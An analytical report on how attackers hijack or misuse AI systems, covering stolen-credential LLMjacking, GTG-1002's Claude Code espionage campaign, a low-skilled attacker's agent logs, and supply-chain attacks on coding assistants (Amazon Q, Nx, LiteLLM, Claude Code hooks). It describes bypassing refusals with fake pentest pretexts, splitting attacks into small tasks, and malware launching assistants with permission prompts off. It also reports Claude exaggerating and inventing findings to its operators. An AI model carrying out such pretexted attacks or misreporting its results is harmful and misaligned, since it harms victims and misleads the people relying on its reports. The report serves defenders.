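The intruder who entered a company's cloud account through a developer's exposed GitHub token in April 2026 ran large jobs at the company's expense and also built a private AI system inside the account. ITmedia reports that the intruder installed agent software and a gateway for routing requests to models on a publicly accessible service, then changed the firewall to reach it from outside. The intruder also searched the company's data warehouse for tables containing API keys and other credentials.

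They also ran a retrieval-augmented generation pipeline over the company's data. This kind of pipeline searches documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a model to write an answer from. The published account does not describe the intruder's questions, so their purpose is unclear. But an intruder who can query the data where it is stored only needs to extract the answers. A few paragraphs of text would not trigger the imaginary retailer's alarm for large outbound transfers, even if they summarised the most valuable records in the database.

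This case involved repurposing and probably data theft. Nobody has reported that the intruder attacked other organisations from the account, although a publicly reachable gateway and fresh credentials would have made that easy.

### A model the provider never sees

UNC6508 is Google's name for a China-linked espionage group that has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America. Google suspects the group of installing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, inside cloud environments it had already broken into. Ticong (2026) points out in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that this would let the group use other people's computing power and keep its prompts away from any commercial AI company that might notice them.

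Google only suspects that UNC6508 was behind the activity, and the press accounts do not describe what the group used the model for. The group may have used the model to help attack other organisations, or only to sort through documents it had already taken.

The group's earlier intrusions make the case more worrying. Google traced them back to 2023, and some went unnoticed for more than a year, which would give an intruder plenty of time to use a victim's processors. In one, the group installed malware that could survive software upgrades. It later used stolen credentials to reach an administrator's account and set up email rules that quietly forwarded selected messages. According to CyberScoop, Google believes the known victims are probably a fraction of the total.

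Attackers can also hide a model easily at a research institution, because staff there already run large computing jobs, often at odd hours and for purposes the security team doesn't follow. Ticong recommends that such organisations trace unexplained use of graphics processors to an approved project and a named person, and treat it as a security problem as well as a cost problem.

### A novice with somebody else's agent

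The attacker in the next case had little skill and took over an agent that someone else had already set up. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* begins with a hacked server belonging to a friend of the researchers. An attacker was using it as a base for further break-ins, and the friend downloaded the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine. The directory held records of break-ins at 14 or more companies and logs of more than 1,000 sessions, mostly with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and some with Codex.

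File dates showed that someone had copied Claude Code onto the server instead of installing it. Its oldest sessions belonged to a software developer who had used it on a rented machine to design websites. An intruder broke into the developer's machine on 2 February 2026, and two weeks later the attacker copied everything on it to a machine they controlled. The logs therefore contained both the developer's ordinary work and the attacker's break-ins.

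The attacker left much of the work to the agent. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* explains that many of the prompts were vague and that Claude filled in the rest, from researching exposed services to writing exploit code and collecting credentials. The attacker also asked Claude to estimate how much ransom the stolen information might bring, and Claude ranked the companies by dollar value in a report titled "Goldmine".

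These logs are much stronger evidence than Symantec's decoy, because they record what the agents did as well as what the operator asked for. But they cover only one attacker, and the models were at least a generation old when OALABS wrote its report.

The models' safeguards rarely interfered. More than 1,000 sessions triggered nine policy violations for Claude and one for Codex. The attacker presented the work as an authorised security test and reworded requests after a refusal. OALABS argues that a legitimate test and a criminal intrusion can look the same except for who has agreed to pay for the report. Its own researchers triggered several violations while building a tool to analyse the logs. Hugging Face's investigators had similarly found that commercial models refused to examine an intruder's commands. Stricter filters would therefore obstruct some defenders, while an attacker could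 switch to a more permissive model.

### Harm to strangers, and suspicion of the owner

The retailer's security team would normally answer "What can go wrong?" with a list of losses to the retailer. These cases give them a reason to include harm to third parties on that list. They also undermine the common belief that a small organisation with no valuable data has little to fear. The website developer was useful to attackers because of an agent that was already running, and the owners of the camera servers would have been useful because of the servers' processors.

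The owner of a hijacked system may also come under suspicion. Biometric Update notes that stolen credentials shift both the cost and the attribution of an attack to the legitimate account holder. If an attack comes from a hijacked cloud account, the target sees the owner's network address. If the attacker uses a stolen key from a separate machine, the target sees that machine's address, and only the model provider sees the key owner's name. An investigator with only one of these records could easily start with the wrong suspect.

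The style of an attack is becoming less useful for correcting the mistake of blaming a hijacked system's owner. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) warns that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation, because AI gives a broad range of skills to people who lack them. In the OALABS case, a person who wrote vague prompts left behind records of a wide-ranging campaign. The published accounts show how misattribution could happen, but they do not report that anyone accused an owner.

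Owners can make both problems less likely. The retailer's chatbot needs to reach only its model provider, the customer database and perhaps a payment service, so the retailer can block all other outbound connections. If that is impractical, an alarm based on how many servers the chatbot contacts would catch scanning that an alarm based on data volume would miss.

Owners should also save the evidence before they clean up. OALABS could reconstruct its case only because the server's owner had copied the attacker's files first. Resetting a password alone leaves the intruder's servers and scheduled jobs running. Ticong advises revoking active sessions and replacing exposed credentials, then removing what the intruder built, then checking what else the compromised account changed.

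### Who can still watch the attacker

Providers of commercial models can examine requests, block some of them and close accounts. How much of that oversight remains after an attacker hijacks a model depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who can read the attacker's requests | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| On a provider's servers, through a stolen key | The provider | The provider or the key's owner |
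| On a server that its owner left open | The server's owner, if it keeps logs | The server's owner |
| In a victim's cloud, where the intruder installed it | The victim, if it finds the model and its logs | The victim or its cloud company |

When an attacker uses a stolen API key, the provider can still see the requests but attributes them to the key's owner. Anthropic was able to describe a politically motivated hacker who used stolen API keys in a campaign against several victims. The hacker still kept the campaign going for some time, so being able to see the requests did not prevent the harm. Closing the account also cuts off the customer who owns the key.

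In the other two rows, there is no model provider to raise an alarm. Safeguards seldom stopped the attacker in the OALABS case, but a provider can still connect activity across many accounts, warn victims and cut off access after its filters fail. IT Brief Australia reports that Google disrupted several of the campaigns it described by disabling accounts and other assets. Google could not have done the same to a model running privately inside a university's cloud, where the university's security staff may be the only people able to notice the misuse.

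### What the owner might owe

The law is unsettled on whether owners are liable when intruders use their systems to attack others. ITmedia warns that a company in this position indirectly becomes a party to the crime, but this is a practical warning rather than a statement of legal liability. Criminal hacking offences generally require knowledge or intent, so an owner who knew nothing of the attack is unlikely to have committed one. The published accounts of these cases don't mention any owner being prosecuted, or being sued by the people attacked.

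Civil liability is harder to predict and varies between countries. In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, a third party suing for negligence would normally have to show that the owner owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the loss. Courts there have often been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate wrongdoing. Separately, a contract with the model provider may make the customer responsible for whatever happens under its credentials. Google at first took this position with the Mexican developers over their bill.

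How the attacker got access would probably matter in a negligence claim. Symantec now tells organisations to assume that attackers will find and test an exposed AI service soon after it appears. An owner who leaves a server open without a password despite such warnings would struggle to argue that its misuse was unforeseeable. A Railway customer whose key leaked through another company's unknown flaw would have a much better defence, at least until Railway told its customers about the breach.

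## A state group directs a commercial AI agent

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers used a deployed AI system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, to do most of the work of breaking into other organisations. They gave the model a false account of who they were. Anthropic describes no break-in to Claude Code itself, whereas an owner who loses a key or a server to an intruder has one to investigate.

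Nearly everything known about the case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it, closing accounts as it found them. It named the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

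### Who did what

The group built a framework that ran Claude Code many times and tracked each attack. It connected the model to security tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to other software. The framework split an attack into small technical jobs, gave each to a separate Claude agent, and used the results to decide what to request next. The tools were mostly open-source programs that any security tester might use, and the group's own programming went into connecting them.

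| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Named the targets and supplied the cover story |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding a way in | Found a flaw, then wrote and tested code to exploit it | Approved the attack |
| Spreading through the network | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Authorised their use on sensitive systems |
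| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole operation | Probably passed continuing access to other teams |

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimates that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

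Anthropic's best-known figure is that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic based this estimate on the operation's tempo, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but did not publish the counts needed to repeat the calculation. The two timed examples put the operator's share of the combined working time between 1% and 14%, depending on which ends of the time ranges one combines. Anthropic also sees only what passes through Claude, so its logs would not show the weeks or months that people may have spent building the framework and choosing targets. The figure is best read as a rough estimate of the AI's share of the hands-on work inside the intrusions.

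*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic study, describes one of the intrusions in more detail. Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server to send commands into the victim's internal cloud network. There it collected keys and tokens and used them to move between systems, adjusting its approach when it met unexpected infrastructure. Claude gathered and compressed tens of thousands of proprietary records, but a person directed the final download to the attackers' machine, the step that would do the most damage and carried the most risk of discovery.

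### A false purpose and false results

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks. The operators got round this by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences, and by keeping each job small enough to look harmless. The two methods reinforced each other, because the story gave an innocent reason for the work as a whole and no single agent received enough of the work to show that the story was false. The low-skilled attacker in the OALABS logs also pretended to be running an authorised test, so this method does not require a state's resources.

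Claude misled its operators too, frequently overstating what it had found and sometimes making things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check every result that mattered, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A framework can automatically detect an invented password by trying it, but a public document mislabelled as a secret is harder to catch because someone has to know what was already public.

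Anthropic discloses little about how it detected the campaign. Its systems were eventually triggered by how sustained the activity was, but it does not say when the activity began, so outsiders cannot tell how long the cover story worked. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than any human could type them. The first version of the announcement gave the rate as thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.

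### Doubts about the evidence

Outsiders can check little of the published account because Anthropic named no victims and included no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses and file signatures, that other defenders can use to search their systems for the same intruder.

Without those traces, only Anthropic, the victims and the authorities can confirm the story. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the victims' names, but publishing network addresses would not necessarily have identified anyone. It published indicators for several other groups in September 2026.

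The OALABS logs, which Anthropic did not help collect, make it hard to doubt that a model trained to refuse attacks could cooperate so fully. They do not confirm anything about GTG-1002.

Anthropic's claim that the campaign was new depends on whether automating a sequence of familiar techniques counts as new. Guru and colleagues compared 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking over a year. GTG-1002 used 30 recognised attack techniques, while the median account used 16 and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. By that measure the group was unremarkable, but the researchers gave it the maximum risk score of 100 because the group's framework let Claude go from one stage of an attack to the next without waiting for instructions. For defenders, this automation probably does count as new, since it determines how much time they have to respond.

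The study added technical detail about the campaign but not the victims' names. The score is not independent confirmation, because Anthropic devised it and Claude graded part of it.

### Was this repurposing?

It is reasonable to argue that the group misused Claude Code without taking it over. Claude Code followed instructions and ran tools, as it does for every customer. Nobody altered it, no other customer lost money or service, and Anthropic could end the group's access by closing its accounts. Google's reports evidently make a similar distinction between using AI as a tool and attacking the model. In February 2026, Google (2026) stated that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threat groups, a term that usually means state-backed hackers. The same announcement described attackers using AI for phishing and malware.

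The case for calling this a takeover is that Anthropic's policies forbid such attacks, so the group had no authority for this use, whatever account it held. Unlike a hired van, Claude can also refuse a request based on its purpose. Those refusals are part of the product Anthropic deployed, and the group had to defeat them.

Under the definition used here, the second answer is better, but the first gets something important right about who has to respond. The organisations that GTG-1002 attacked faced an ordinary intrusion at unusual speed, and would have needed the same defences against a large human team. Anthropic's other customers had nothing to repair. Only Anthropic's own threat model has to change, to include an adversary who looks like a customer and to list the agent's ability to act as an asset, alongside the weights and the customers' data.

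It also has to look at more than one request at a time, because the evidence of an attack lies in the combination. A request to check whether a login works is normal for a coding agent, so a profile of the agent's purpose, such as the one Copty and colleagues propose, would probably let it through. Anthropic responded in 2025 by improving its classifiers, the automated filters that flag harmful activity, and by starting work on early detection of autonomous attacks. By June 2026 it was also blocking some prohibited requests to its most capable models in real time. It now directs legitimate security staff to a verification programme for riskier work that attackers and defenders both do.

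Verification counters the cover story directly, because an operator who claims to work for a security firm has to prove it. It also delays honest testers and incident responders, whom filters already obstruct, and makes a verified account more valuable to a thief.

### Many accounts, one customer

To connect suspicious requests, a vendor first has to know which accounts belong together. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described two China-linked groups whose methods make this difficult. One, UNC6201, tried to use a publicly available script that registers premium accounts in bulk. The script is supposed to get past CAPTCHAs, complete the text-message check, confirm that the account works and then immediately cancel the subscription. The group could then treat each account as disposable.

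The other group, UNC5673, has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia. It used relay software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts and sends each user's request through one of them. Pooling lets several people share the cost. It can also spread the stages of one attack across accounts and companies with no visible connection, so each vendor's investigators might see only a few innocuous technical questions. GTG-1002 hid the whole of its attack from its agents in a similar way, by giving each one only part of it.

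A different kind of abuse shows how large a pool of accounts can get. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba of running more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect answers for training rival models. At the peak, these accounts exchanged nearly three million messages a day with Claude. That is at most about 860 per account on average, which a busy coding agent could plausibly generate in a day of legitimate work. A per-account limit low enough to stop the operation would therefore also have annoyed paying customers.

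Google suggests that vendors look for signs of the relays in network data. This should help detect groups that use well-known relay software carelessly. Finding a relay is weaker evidence of bad intent, because the software is public and developers use it to manage their own accounts. Attackers can also use stolen keys to avoid being recognised.

### A year later

Anthropic stated in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its threat report for September, that every class of attacker it had investigated now used the operating model of the 2025 campaign. The report covers notable cases, not typical ones, so it cannot show how common the practice is.

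Its main espionage case concerns a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. The group's methods and targets resemble those of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It also tampered with the systems of at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, so that guests' devices connected to the group's servers. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

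GTG-20006 used agents to break in, as GTG-1002 had, but also to keep its malicious software working. Agents checked whether security products had started to recognise the software and, if so, rewrote and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Security companies have long relied on each new detection creating days or weeks of work for an attacker. Anthropic argues that this burden now falls back on the defender, "at least in theory". A detection based on what an intruder does, such as registering an unfamiliar device to a victim's account, should survive a rewrite of the software better than one based on what the file looks like.

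People still made each targeting decision, and mostly intervened to adjust the written instructions that guided the agents. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* reports that the security company TrendAI, reviewing this and other campaigns, found no evidence of Russian hacking without human supervision. More autonomy does not always mean more harm, since several of the most serious intrusions in Anthropic's report came from operations in which a person directed every step.

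The label "state group" seems less certain in another case. GTG-10007 was a Chinese-speaking espionage operation, probably based in Changsha, that targeted about 50 organisations. Its AI agents searched for unknown flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Thirteen more agents collected foreign military and government material on a schedule, whether or not anyone was at work. Two of the operators were undergraduates. Anthropic describes the collection as matching state priorities, but this does not show that a state employed the operators.

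### Frameworks that anyone can download

GTG-1002 had to build its own framework, but attackers in 2026 could download one. ARTEX appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July as a free tool for authorised security testing, and attackers were using it by August. Its author withdrew it in October because of the abuse, but copies and a paid edition still circulate. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet by early November.

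The best-documented attack is by Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a group aligned with the Chinese state. From September it used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. Most of these attempts failed, according to *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* (2026). The group did compromise ConnectWise, whose software other firms use to manage their customers' computers. From there, Infosecurity Magazine reports, it tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 environments, making 2,900 attempts a minute. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 that the group had compromised, or about 7%, a low success rate that matters less when attempts take so little effort.

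IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* (2026) reports that Google's analysts saw a similar framework, CAIRN, in attacks on the American aerospace industry. The patch-comparing system they found on an exposed server is called exploit_agent. Its operator left comments in Russian and seems to have been interested mainly in French media, entertainment and education websites.

These frameworks reduce an attacker's dependence on a vendor's agent. Claude Code combines a model with a surrounding program that runs the tools and keeps the notes. ARTEX supplies a surrounding program designed for break-ins and lets its user choose the model. If Anthropic closes an attacker's account, the tools, notes and target list remain on the attacker's own server, and the attacker only has to connect another model.

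But a framework still needs a model to interpret unexpected error messages and choose which of forty services to try first, and small differences in the model's reliability compound over many steps. Suppose an intrusion requires 50 correct decisions. A model that is right 99% of the time on each decision will complete about 61% of its attempts, while one that is right 95% of the time will complete about 8%. Real frameworks allow retries and many targets need fewer steps, so the actual gap is narrower, but it still gives attackers a reason to want a good model.

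Their behaviour supports this. The operator of exploit_agent had connected it to several leading commercial models as well as local ones, and a configuration file labelled the API keys as being for automatic exploitation. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a Chinese espionage group that used a switching program to send its questions to Claude, Gemini or Codex. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service that its sellers advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial ones. A Chinese-speaking attacker who stole about 67,000 people's data from South Korean banks combined ARTEX with Claude Code, so the framework had not replaced the vendor's agent.

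Attackers don't need the best or most closely guarded model. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX mostly used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family. The FBI attributed this to the models' balance of ability and cost, and to the absence of noticeable safeguards when a user described the work as a security test. Such models are evidently good enough to find neglected supplier portals and old services, the targets against which the FBI considers ARTEX most effective. Some attackers avoid outside providers by running a model on a machine they have compromised.

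A vendor that closes an attacker's account can interrupt an operation but is much less able to end the campaign. TrendAI followed a hacker who was using an American AI service to steal passwords inside a compromised network. When the service stopped working reliably, the hacker switched to a Chinese one. TrendAI could not link the hacker to a known group.

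## Coding assistants turned against their developers

An attacker who wants an agent doesn't have to set one up, because many programmers already run one on their own computers. A coding assistant such as Claude Code, Codex or Amazon Q reads a project's files, changes them, and runs commands to build and test the result. It usually works with the programmer's own permissions, so it can reach their cloud credentials and the tokens that allow changes to shared code. It can also hide an attacker's activity, because opening hundreds of files and running unfamiliar commands is normal for a coding assistant but would look suspicious in most other programs.

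Assistants also leave credentials in unexpected places. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked about it again, the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a file in the project folder. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* cites the security company Apiiro, which reported in early November 2026 that public code repositories contained 104,185 copies of this file. Only about 1% of them (at least 1,122) contained a secret, but a thief can search all of them automatically.

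Developers are checking fewer of the commands that their assistants run. *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands* (Rojas, 2026) describes a feature that GitHub released for general use in October. A language model evaluates each command that Copilot proposes, approves those that seem clearly safe, and refers the rest to the developer. This reduces interruptions but gives the developer fewer chances to notice a strange command.

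### How tampering reaches the assistant

In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software or components that the victim trusts and installs. Developers build programs with packages of reusable code, which they download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). A malicious package can control a coding assistant without being part of it, because any program running under the developer's account can start the assistant and give it instructions.

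Many assistants are extensions, or add-ons to a code editor, so anyone who can alter the extension's next release can alter the assistant for all its users. Configuration files set the assistant's behaviour for a particular project and are often shared with the project's code, so one person's change reaches every colleague who downloads the latest copy. Skills are bundles of instructions and code that equip an agent for a new task, and users may get them from strangers through a public marketplace.

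Each of these routes requires the victim to install something or open a project, but instructions hidden in an email or web page require neither.

### Amazon Q: an instruction to delete

In July 2025 an attacker planted an instruction in the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular editor. The assistant was to carry out a "cleaning". AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) explains that this meant deleting the developer's local files, along with stored data, servers and user accounts at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business.

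AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the tampering to a GitHub token in the extension's automated build system. The token had broader permissions than it needed, and the attacker used it to add malicious code to the extension's public source code. The release process then automatically included that code.

CyberInsider reports that the security researcher Michael Bargury used GitHub's records to date the first malicious change to 13 July. According to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025), Amazon published the compromised version on 17 July and began investigating six days later, on 23 July, after outside researchers reported a problem.

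A syntax error stopped the malicious code from running, so the assistant did none of what the attacker asked, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems. AWS's bulletin does not give the number of installations. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) mentions speculation that a working version could have put a million developers at risk. The losses would probably have been much smaller, because the model might have refused, and many developers' credentials would not have allowed the deletions. The attacker claimed to be exposing "AI security theater", so the error may have been deliberate.

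An assistant that obeyed would have been a confused deputy, because the attacker had no permission to delete a customer's servers but the customer's credentials might have allowed the deletion.

### Nx: malware that put the victim's AI to work

The following month, attackers succeeded in using their victims' assistants. They compromised Nx, a tool for building large software projects, which had 4.6 million downloads a week according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI tools to compromise Nx developer package* traces the compromise to a flaw that entered one of the project's automated workflows on 21 August. The attackers submitted a specially worded proposal for a code change, which made the workflow reveal the token for publishing Nx on npm. On 26 August they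 used the token to publish eight malicious versions.

npm can run a script as soon as a package is installed, and the attackers used this feature to start their malware. The script checked whether the computer had the command-line version of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If it found one, it asked the assistant to search the machine for secrets. Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* lists cryptocurrency wallets, GitHub and npm tokens, private keys and files of environment variables among the targets. The malware then used stolen GitHub tokens to post what it had found, lightly disguised, in new public repositories. Anyone who knew the repositories' naming pattern could therefore collect the secrets too.

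The assistants normally ask permission before doing anything risky, but the script started them with settings that turned these requests off. Permission requests protect a developer from an assistant's mistakes but offer little protection from another program that runs under the same account and can choose the settings the assistant starts with.

Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares the technique to the older practice of using trusted tools that the victim has already installed. An assistant gives attackers an extra advantage, because a request in plain English can cover file names and folder layouts that the malware's author never anticipated. But a conventional script could have found most of the items on Kaspersky's list, because wallets and keys are usually stored in well-known places. The published accounts do not separate what the assistants found from what the rest of the malware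 could have collected without them.

The malicious versions stayed available for just over five hours, according to the security company StepSecurity (2025). An automated scanner run by Socket, where Gooding and colleagues work, flagged the malware. According to Okta, the attackers stole thousands of developer credentials. GitGuardian, which searches for leaked secrets, counted 2,349 distinct ones and found as many as 1,346 repositories matching the attackers' naming pattern.

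### LiteLLM: the keys to many models at once

LiteLLM is a gateway that routes requests to different AI models, rather than an assistant. Developers often install it without choosing to, because agent frameworks and other AI tools depend on it. It also handles an organisation's keys for several model providers, so an attacker who compromises it can collect them all at once.

In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP attacked LiteLLM through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner used in LiteLLM's build system. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* says the group took over an automated account belonging to Trivy and released a malicious version of the scanner on 19 March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says stolen credentials probably then let the group upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI on 24 March, bypassing the project's normal release process.

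The malware copied cloud credentials, passwords and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. No AI model took part in the theft. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups.

A bug exposed the malware. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, the second version contained a file that kept launching copies of itself until it crashed a computer at the company FutureSearch, whose researchers then investigated. Separately, BoostSecurity's researchers and others identified the target from the group's boast about a project with more than 35,000 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity.

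LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. That is hard to reconcile with Integrity360's timeline, in which FutureSearch discovered them 69 minutes after the first upload. LiteLLM's own advice covers anyone who installed the package without specifying a version during a period of over five hours.

The number of victims is also uncertain. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate internet domains. One employee's password could be enough to put a company's domain in the archive, so the count does not show that attackers entered 2,488 corporate networks.

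LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but another attack succeeded in October despite the changes. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the October attack to a master key that LiteLLM staff had accidentally put in a public repository in May. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, the team noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. That key gave access to an experimental platform for AI agents, which proposed code changes using the GitHub token of one of the organisation's owners. On 10 October the attacker took that token and used it to gain control of all LiteLLM's repositories.

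The attacker still needed a way to publish. Releases had required an account tied to one laptop in LiteLLM's office, but earlier that week the team had relaxed the rule so that two engineers could release urgent fixes. The attacker stole both engineers' tokens and used one to start a release on 21 October and the other to approve it. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that the build drew its code from a repository with almost the same name as the real one, so the packages were malicious but carried valid signatures. A signature confirms which build system produced a package, and the attacker controlled that system.

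PyPI recorded about 49,000 downloads of this version in under two hours. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if the developer never used LiteLLM, and it searched for login files belonging to Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, an AI code editor. Less than five hours after the release, according to The Vanguard USA, the attacker had begun checking which AI models the stolen AWS credentials could access. This looks like preparation for LLMjacking. The attacker had got into LiteLLM through the agent platform, and apparently also wanted access to models belonging to LiteLLM's users.

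### MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE: a settings file that fetched a backdoor

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attacks by a suspected North Korean group it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports multiple intrusions at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. The press accounts do not give the number of victims or identify who first noticed the attacks.

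The group's members first posed as recruiters, using AI-generated profile photos, and directed their targets to fake meeting sites, where the targets ran what they took to be a diagnostic script for fixing a problem with the call. Once inside a company, the group changed the Claude Code settings files in the company's internal code repositories. From then on, starting the assistant in one of those projects also downloaded SOMBERMEME, a backdoor that gives the attacker hidden access. According to Help Net Security, the group also created GitHub tokens and named them after Microsoft Copilot so that they would look like part of an approved AI tool.

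The attack worked without a software flaw in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* explains that a hook is a command that the program runs automatically at a set point, such as when it finishes a task. Developers use hooks to format code or enforce a project's rules, and value them because they run every time, regardless of the model's output. Cornelißen's *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (2026) points out that Claude Code's documentation encourages teams to store the settings file with their code so that everyone gets the same configuration. So one person with permission to change the repository can run a command on every colleague's computer. Google did not disclose which type of hook the group used.

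The model's training to refuse attacks was irrelevant, because the command ran without the model choosing it. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes Google describing agents' hooks as a way into companies. In these cases, though, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE was already inside, and the settings file helped it spread to more developers. The file could also give the group persistence, meaning control that lasts through a restart, an update or the end of a session. If a company cleaned an infected laptop but left the project unchanged, the next launch of Claude Code would download the backdoor again.

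Ordinary code editors have a similar weakness. Naumaan and Rubio, researchers at the security company Proofpoint, describe a campaign that resembles earlier North Korean activity, though they have not tied it to a known group. In April and May 2026, the attackers sent developers at almost 100 organisations more than 250 emails with links to fake coding assignments. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto* explains that a file in each assignment ran when the developer opened the project's folder. VS Code first showed a prompt to confirm that the developer trusted the folder, but Cursor ran the file without one.

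The website AI Productivity reports that malicious npm packages also wrote themselves into developers' Claude Code startup settings. It lists 32 affected packages with a combined total of about 117,000 weekly downloads. If the report is right, outsiders can plant the same kind of startup command through a package, without first breaking into a company's repositories.

### OpenClaw skills and the marketplace scanner

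OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, often with broad access to files and accounts. In February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files for malware, reported security problems in OpenClaw's add-on skills. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed malicious packages disguised as ordinary skills, with hidden code for running unauthorised commands. Such a skill could download more malware or copy the user's data.

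OpenClaw's public marketplace, ClawHub, now has VirusTotal scan every skill published there. The scanner examines what the code does and looks for unsafe instructions, then approves the skill, attaches a warning or blocks it. This is more useful than only checking a skill against a list of known malware, because anyone can write a new skill in minutes.

Google does not report how many malicious skills the scanner misses, and acknowledges that they are hard to tell from legitimate ones. A backup skill and a malicious one might both read a folder and send its contents to a server, differing in who controls the server. A skill could also fetch its harmful part after passing the scan. Scanning cannot protect someone who ignores a warning or installs a skill from elsewhere. Even a legitimate skill can cause harm if it handles passwords insecurely, because a malicious skill or hidden instruction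 could then expose them.

### When the AI did the attacker's work

These attacks all involved AI software, but in several of them the model did nothing for the attacker. Defenders can't rely on a model's refusal to stop an attack that doesn't need the model's cooperation.

| Case | The AI's part | Could a refusal have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | The attacker meant the assistant to delete data, but the code failed | Yes, if the code had worked |
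| Nx | Assistants searched victims' computers for secrets | Partly, because the malware was already running |
| LiteLLM | None in the theft itself | No |
| MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE | Claude Code ran a command at a set point, without a decision by the model | No |
| OpenClaw skills | Varies with the skill | Only where a skill relies on instructions to the model |

Nx is the clearest example of repurposing, because the thief used the assistants on their owners' machines. Amazon Q was an attempt at it. The altered Claude Code settings are a marginal case, since the group could have used any program that runs a shared script when it starts. The two LiteLLM compromises stole credentials, which somebody may have used later for repurposing.

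### How far Google's judgement holds

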